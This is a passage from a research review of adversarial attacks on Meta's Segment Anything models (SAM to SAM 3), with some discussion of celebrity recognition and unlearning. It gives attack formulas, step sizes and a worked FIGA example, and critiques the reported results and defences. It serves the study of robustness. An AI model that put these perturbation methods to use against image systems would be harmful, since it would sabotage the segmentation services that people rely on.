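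The closest thing to a test of names is an example with a fictional character. Carion and colleagues combined SAM 3 with a language model that can also process images, and asked for "the stronger Mario" on a banner with pixel-art figures. SAM 3 returned no masks for "stronger Mario" or "Mario". The language model then tried "pixel character", received four masks and picked the right one. One drawing is weak evidence about photographs of real people, but the example shows how a language model could help get around SAM 3's limits. A language model that recognised a politician could ask SAM 3 for "man in a grey suit" and select the correct mask. As with LangSAM, a model other than the segmentation model would then have to identify the person.

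Anyone who repeats the Warsaw test on SAM 3 will have to word the prompts carefully. *Training-Free Generalized Few-Shot Segmentation through Open-Vocabulary Semantic Arbitration* (2026) reports that SAM 3 returned no masks for prompts of the form "a photo of a" followed by an object, even though it responds to the bare word. Using the phrasings that work for CLIP could therefore suggest that SAM 3 cannot recognise people whom it can. In *ENEAS* (2026), a test on scenes chosen to be difficult, SAM 3 also produced about eight false detections for every real person it found, partly because it marked statues and a painting as people. A search for a named politician might similarly mark election posters.

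### Remedies that nobody tried on LangSAM

Jankowski and colleagues suggest, but did not try, three ways to remove knowledge of celebrities: filtering the data before training, finding and resetting the neurons that hold most of the information, and using other unlearning techniques, which aim to remove specific knowledge from a trained model. For LangSAM, all three would have to start with GroundingDINO.

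Filtering has the most evidence behind it. *DataComp* (2023), a project that assembled a large public pool of images and captions, blurs faces by default and reports that this has a negligible effect on how well models trained on the images perform. *Privacy Blur* (2025) found that replacing the whole face with its average colour, which removes more information, preserved performance at least as well as ordinary blurring. The text can be filtered too. According to Hintersdorf and colleagues, the makers of the smaller caption collection had replaced celebrities' names with general words such as "actor".

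A filter would have to be thorough. When a celebrity appeared once among the 2.8 million pairs, one of the CLIP models still identified the person in about 25% of cases, and with ten appearances, it did so in about two thirds. A face detector that misses one photograph in ten would leave quite a few pictures of anyone famous in the data.

Jankowski and colleagues point to a method for finding the responsible neurons, which applies Shapley values, the basis of SHAP, to individual neurons. This would have used explanation for debugging, as Biecek recommends. Neurons that respond to faces in general may be easy to find. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) used automatically generated descriptions of neurons to find them, even in models trained on blurred images. But a neuron that responds to any face does not identify anyone, and a more specific one may also respond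 to other things. Hintersdorf and colleagues mention a neuron in CLIP that responds to both pictures of Jesus and crosses, so resetting it would probably affect more than his likeness.

A model that had lost all knowledge of individual celebrities could still guess from "Angelina" that it should look for a woman, and would score about 21% precision on the Warsaw test. So 11% would be the wrong target for a repeat of the test, whichever method someone tries.

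## Can altered pixels destroy the masks?

Nobody designs a snowfall to confuse SAM. In the third Warsaw test, the researchers did design the disturbance. They computed changes to the pixels of a photograph that would ruin the mask while altering the picture as little as possible. The usual name for such a change is an adversarial perturbation, and Jankowski and colleagues define it as the δ that solves

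min over δ of −‖f(x) − f(x + δ)‖ + λ‖δ‖

Here x is the image and f(x) is the mask that SAM draws on it. The first term shrinks as the new mask moves further from the original. The second grows with the size of the pixel change, and λ sets how much extra pixel change is acceptable for a given amount of mask damage. The group's white-box attacks don't minimise this sum directly. They move the mask away from the original in small steps, which tends to keep the total pixel change small.

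### Every pixel, one pixel or a few thousand

A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can therefore compute a gradient, which gives for each pixel how fast an error would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses only the sign of each gradient and moves every pixel by the same amount. In its original form, it moves the output away from the correct answer. The Warsaw version, FGSM*, moves it towards a mask Y that the attacker chooses:

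X ← X − ε · sign(∇ ‖σ(SAM(p, X)) − Y‖²)

The function σ turns SAM's raw scores into values between 0 and 1, p is the prompt, and the step ε is one grey level on a scale from 0 to 255. If brightening a pixel would take the mask further from Y, the method darkens that pixel by one level. Otherwise, it brightens the pixel by one level. It then recomputes the gradients and repeats. Y can be any shape, and the researchers made SAM return masks that spelled out words, although this took many iterations and they tried it only on a small scale.

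The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) ranks the pixels by their influence on the output and changes them one at a time. This leaves most of the picture untouched but is slow.

The group's own method, the Focused Iterative Gradient Attack (FIGA), changes the k pixels with the largest gradients in each round. With k = 1 it is equivalent to JSMA, and with k equal to the number of pixels it works like FGSM. Here is one round on a made-up row of five pixels, with k = 2 and a step of 5:

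| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.2 | −0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| After selection | 0 | −0.9 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Change to the pixel | 0 | +5 | 0 | −5 | 0 |

Selection depends on the size of a pixel's gradient, regardless of sign, so pixel 2 comes first. The size doesn't affect how much a selected pixel changes, so pixels 2 and 4 both change by 5.

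The group used an automatic search over settings to choose k = 2653 and a step of 5. In a 1,024 by 1,024 image, that value of k is about 0.25% of the pixels per round, though later rounds can select different ones.

### A hundred people, each in a box

The researchers picked 100 photographs from SAM's training set, each showing one person. They thought using training images would give the model a slight advantage. LangSAM's detector drew a box around the person in response to a word such as "person", and the box stayed fixed during the attack. The researchers tried to make SAM produce the inverse of the correct mask, with the background marked and the person left out.

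Biecek's group tested two white-box methods, FGSM* and FIGA, and two black-box methods, SimBA and EBAD. The table gives the mean IoU, in per cent, between the masks before and after the attack, so a low score means a successful attack. The last two columns refer to the images for "person".

| Attack | "person" | "human" | "man" | Mean squared error | Largest change to a pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
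| FGSM* | 1.4 | 5.7 | 3.3 | 13 | 11.6 |
| FIGA | 1.7 | 19.0 | 19.0 | 7 | 254.2 |
| SimBA | 67.0 | 67.5 | 68.1 | 2,927 | 226.4 |
| EBAD | 96.0 | 94.0 | 93.0 | 29,549 | 247.6 |

Both white-box attacks destroyed the masks. A mean squared error of 13 means a typical change of √13 ≈ 3.6 grey levels, which is hard to see. We can't tell from the scores whether SAM returned inverted masks, because an empty mask would also have an IoU of 0 with the original.

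FIGA roughly halves the squared error, but it alters some pixels almost from black to white. With steps of 5, it must alter the same pixel at least 51 times to change it by 254. Few pixels can have changed this much, because a squared error of 7 allows at most about one value in 9,000 to change by 254.

It is doubtful that this makes FIGA's changes "less noticeable", as Jankowski and colleagues put it. Squared error is averaged over the whole picture, so a few bright specks barely raise it even if a viewer would spot them at once. Their printed examples of invisible changes come from the FGSM approach, and they did not ask anyone to compare the pictures. They also say that FIGA is faster than JSMA, but they give no running times and leave JSMA out of their table of results, so readers cannot check FIGA's advantage over JSMA, one of the two methods it is supposed to improve on.

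### A slightly different box, a little noise

The group computed the white-box attacks for "person" and then tried the same altered images with "human" and "man". Since SAM receives only the box, not the word, the results for "human" and "man" measure how well an attack works when the box changes. The paper doesn't report how much the boxes differed, so this may have been an easy test.

The FGSM* attack remained largely effective despite it, but FIGA's mean IoU rose to 19%, with a standard deviation of about 24 points, so a large part of the mask must have returned in some photographs.

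The researchers also added increasing amounts of random noise to the attacked images, expecting it to push them out of the narrow range of pixel values in which the attack works. FIGA abruptly lost its effect, as expected. FGSM* still worked on average when the noise had a standard deviation of 3.6, as large as the attack's own typical change, and only much stronger noise restored the masks.

Biecek's group concludes that random noise is not an effective defence. That is fair for FGSM* at low noise levels, but the recovery at high levels shows that SAM copes better with heavy random noise than with a faint pattern aimed at it. FIGA's result matters for using the attack outside the laboratory, because saving, compressing or resizing an image also introduces small errors. On this evidence, FGSM* is the better attack unless the number of altered pixels matters most.

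### Does SAM resist black-box attacks?

The abstract of the Warsaw study reports that SAM has "resistance to black-box attacks". This claim is based on two methods, although the study cites an earlier black-box attack designed specifically for SAM.

SimBA needs only the model's outputs. It tries random patterns and keeps those that move the output in the desired direction. The group used a version that filters out fine-grained noise. SimBA lowered the IoU to 67% with a typical change of 54 grey levels, which anyone would notice. The result also depends on how many tries the attacker gets, which the paper doesn't report.

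EBAD computes its perturbation on a group of stand-in models, or surrogates, in the hope that whatever fools all of them will also fool the target. In this study, it left SAM's mask almost intact. Jankowski and colleagues suspect that the surrogates were too different from SAM. One had 44.5 million parameters, whereas SAM has 636 million. If they are right, the attack failed more because of the choice of surrogates than because SAM is robust.

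EBAD's squared error is a more serious problem. An error of 29,549 means a typical change of about 172 grey levels out of 255. Two pictures of random noise, with every grey level equally likely, would have an error of about 10,800 (255²/6). The attacked photographs should have been unrecognisable, yet SAM supposedly drew nearly the same masks on them. The paper doesn't explain this. A mistake in comparing the images seems more likely than a mask surviving such damage. If so, the strength of the attack is unknown, and the 96% is poor evidence that SAM resisted it.

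Other researchers got further by using a small SAM as the surrogate for a large one. In *Practical Region-level Attack against Segment Anything Models*, Shen, Li and Wang (2024) computed perturbations on the version with 91 million parameters and tried them on the one with 636 million, which had a similar design and training. They changed no pixel value by more than 8 levels out of 255, and the attacker didn't know where in a chosen region the user would click. Mean IoU on the large model fell to 9%, compared with 41% for a simpler attack not adapted for transfer.

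Their results on other SAM variants were mixed, with 3% for one and 57% for another at the same attack strength. They also uploaded a few hand-picked images to Meta's online demonstration of SAM. Some of the attacks worked, but the service resisted them better than the models in the laboratory did. They give no success rate for this test.

These results all concern clicks, while the Warsaw test used boxes, and the type of prompt affects whether an attack succeeds. *Robust SAM* (Long, Xu and colleagues, 2025) counted an attack as successful only if it reduced IoU below 0.5 for both a point and a box. An attack designed for points succeeded on 3% of images from SAM's training collection, even with pixel changes of up to 16 levels. The paper's own attack, designed for both prompt types, succeeded on 76%, but it used the model's weights.

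Lu, Yang and Wang, in *Unsegment Anything by Simulating Deformation*, tested points and boxes together and found much weaker transfer. Perturbations computed on the small SAM reduced mean IoU to 52% on that model and 69% on the large one, where only 23% of masks fell below 50%. They regard their attack as a way for image owners to stop strangers from cutting out objects with a click, so they would see a SAM that resisted such attacks as a setback.

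The closest thing to an attack on LangSAM comes from Qin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SAM Encoder Breach by Adversarial Simplicial Complex Triggers Downstream Model Failures*. They used only SAM's public image encoder and had no access to the gradients of the systems they attacked. One of these was Grounded SAM, which, like LangSAM, joins a text-driven detector to SAM. The attack cut its mean average precision from 51% to 29%. A system that maps roads in satellite images found 68% of them before the attack and 20% after.

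These systems reuse or adapt SAM's encoder, so the attacker already knows an important part of them. In Grounded SAM, the altered image also passes through the detector, which may account for some of the loss. Even so, a company that builds a product on SAM can't rely on keeping its own additions secret to protect it.

Resistance to black-box attacks would also offer limited protection, because Meta publishes SAM's weights. Anyone who knows that a system runs the released model can prepare a white-box attack on their own copy.

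### SAM 2 and SAM 3

FGSM* and FIGA compute a new perturbation for every photograph. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that an attacker computes once and adds to any image, which makes it far more practical for attacking video or a stream of pictures.

In *Vanish into Thin Air*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that DarkSAM, a universal attack on the original SAM, reduced SAM's performance by 98% but SAM 2's by only 22%. They attribute the difference partly to SAM 2's memory of earlier frames. They then designed a universal attack for SAM 2, assuming access to the public weights and allowing changes of up to 10 levels. It reduced mean IoU from above 76% to between 34% and 53%, depending on the model version, the prompt type and whether the input was video or single images. This damage is serious, but much less than FGSM* did to SAM.

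Wang, Zhang and Yang attacked SAM 3 under text prompts in *Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation* (August 2026). They had the model's weights and used 100 training images. With changes of up to 8 levels, their pattern cut average precision over five datasets from 59% to 19%. When changes were limited to 4 levels, precision was still 57%, and at 16 levels it was 6%. The 8-level pattern also cut the updated SAM 3.1's precision from 46% to 14% without any adjustment.

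A month later, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), some of whom had worked on the SAM 2 attack, reported even larger losses in *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation*. They tested SAM 3, SAM 3.1 and the compact EfficientSAM3. Under text prompts, adding a single pattern to every frame cut average IoU from 70% to 4.6% on video and from 78% to 4.0% on images. They computed the pattern with SAM 3's open weights and allowed changes of up to 10 levels. The averages probably combine a separate pattern for each model, since the paper also reports how well patterns made for one model work on another.

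Point and box prompts held up better than text prompts. When a box guided SAM 3 through a video, IoU under attack was between 25% and 41%. The type of prompt may not fully explain the difference, because the researchers tested text only on SA-CO, the dataset they had used to compute the pattern, and tested points and boxes on three others. An attack usually works best on images similar to those used to create it.

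The two SAM 3 papers report very different results for the older attack on SAM 2. Wang and colleagues adapted it to SAM 3 and found that it hardly worked, lowering average precision from 59% to 57%. The attack's inventors report that it left SAM 3 with an IoU of 1.2% under text prompts on SA-CO. The measures and datasets differ, but not by enough to explain the gap. The inventors allowed slightly larger changes and trained for 15 passes instead of one, which may explain the difference.

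The Warsaw group's two failed black-box attacks may only mean that the attackers stopped too early. The same method can look harmless or very damaging depending on who tunes it and for how long, so a failed attack is less conclusive than a successful one, which proves that a weakness exists.

### Training SAM to withstand attacks

Jankowski and colleagues believe that adversarial training could make SAM much more robust to white-box attacks, but they didn't test this. In adversarial training, developers attack the model, then train it on the altered images paired with the correct masks. This may make the model worse at ordinary pictures.

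Training SAM on adversarial images can greatly reduce its accuracy on ordinary ones. In *ASAM*, Li, Xiao and Tang (2024) fine-tuned a small part of the model on conventional adversarial images and tested it on 14 ordinary datasets. Mean IoU fell from 77% to 54% on one half of them and from 76% to 56% on the other. When they instead trained it on realistic generated images that SAM segmented poorly, accuracy rose by one or two points. They report results only on unattacked images, so their work doesn't show whether either kind of training made SAM harder to attack.

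Long and colleagues retrained only 512 of SAM's roughly 94 million parameters, all in the last layers of its image encoder. The table gives their mean IoU results, in per cent, on images from SAM's training collection.

| Test | Original SAM | Retrained SAM |
|---|---|---|
| Attack designed for boxes | 17.2 | 41.5 |
| Attack designed for points | 23.7 | 52.2 |
| Attack designed for both | 8.1 | 36.0 |
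| No attack, box prompt | 94.0 | 74.0 |
| No attack, point prompt | 32.0 | 28.7 |

The retrained model is clearly harder to attack, but attacks still remove about half of the mask or more, and its accuracy on ordinary pictures falls by 20 percentage points when it is prompted with a box. On VOC, which supplied the training images, the drop with a box was only 6 percentage points, and accuracy with a single point rose from 54% to 71%. The model may simply have learned which object VOC's annotators would choose when a click is ambiguous.

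The attacked images also appear to have been made in advance, against the original SAM. Someone with the retrained weights could compute new perturbations against the retrained model, and a defence must withstand such attacks to be reliable.

Wang and colleagues retrained the later stages of SAM 3 on clean and attacked images, leaving its image encoder unchanged, and then attacked it again. Accuracy on clean images stayed at about 60%, but the old pattern still cut accuracy to 21%. A new pattern, computed against the retrained model, cut it only to 32%. An attacker can still use the old pattern, so 21% is the better measure of the retrained model's robustness. The new pattern's weaker result suggests that the search for it was inadequate.

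Defenses that need less computation did worse. Prompting SAM 3 for the same object in several phrasings and combining the results reduced its precision on clean images from 59% to 17%. For video, discarding objects whose masks jump between frames almost removed the effect of the attack in some settings, but it lowered scores on clean frames by up to 17 points. Zhou and colleagues tried distorting the input and deleting some of the model's weights. Both hurt performance on clean images, and the attack still worked.

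The image encoder may be the best place for a repair. When Wang and colleagues removed parts of their attack one at a time, it weakened most without the part that distorts the encoder's features. Retraining only the later stages helped little on SAM 3, perhaps because those stages still receive features that the attack has distorted. The gains from changing just 512 numbers in the original SAM's encoder fit this explanation, although the two experiments used different models and attacks.
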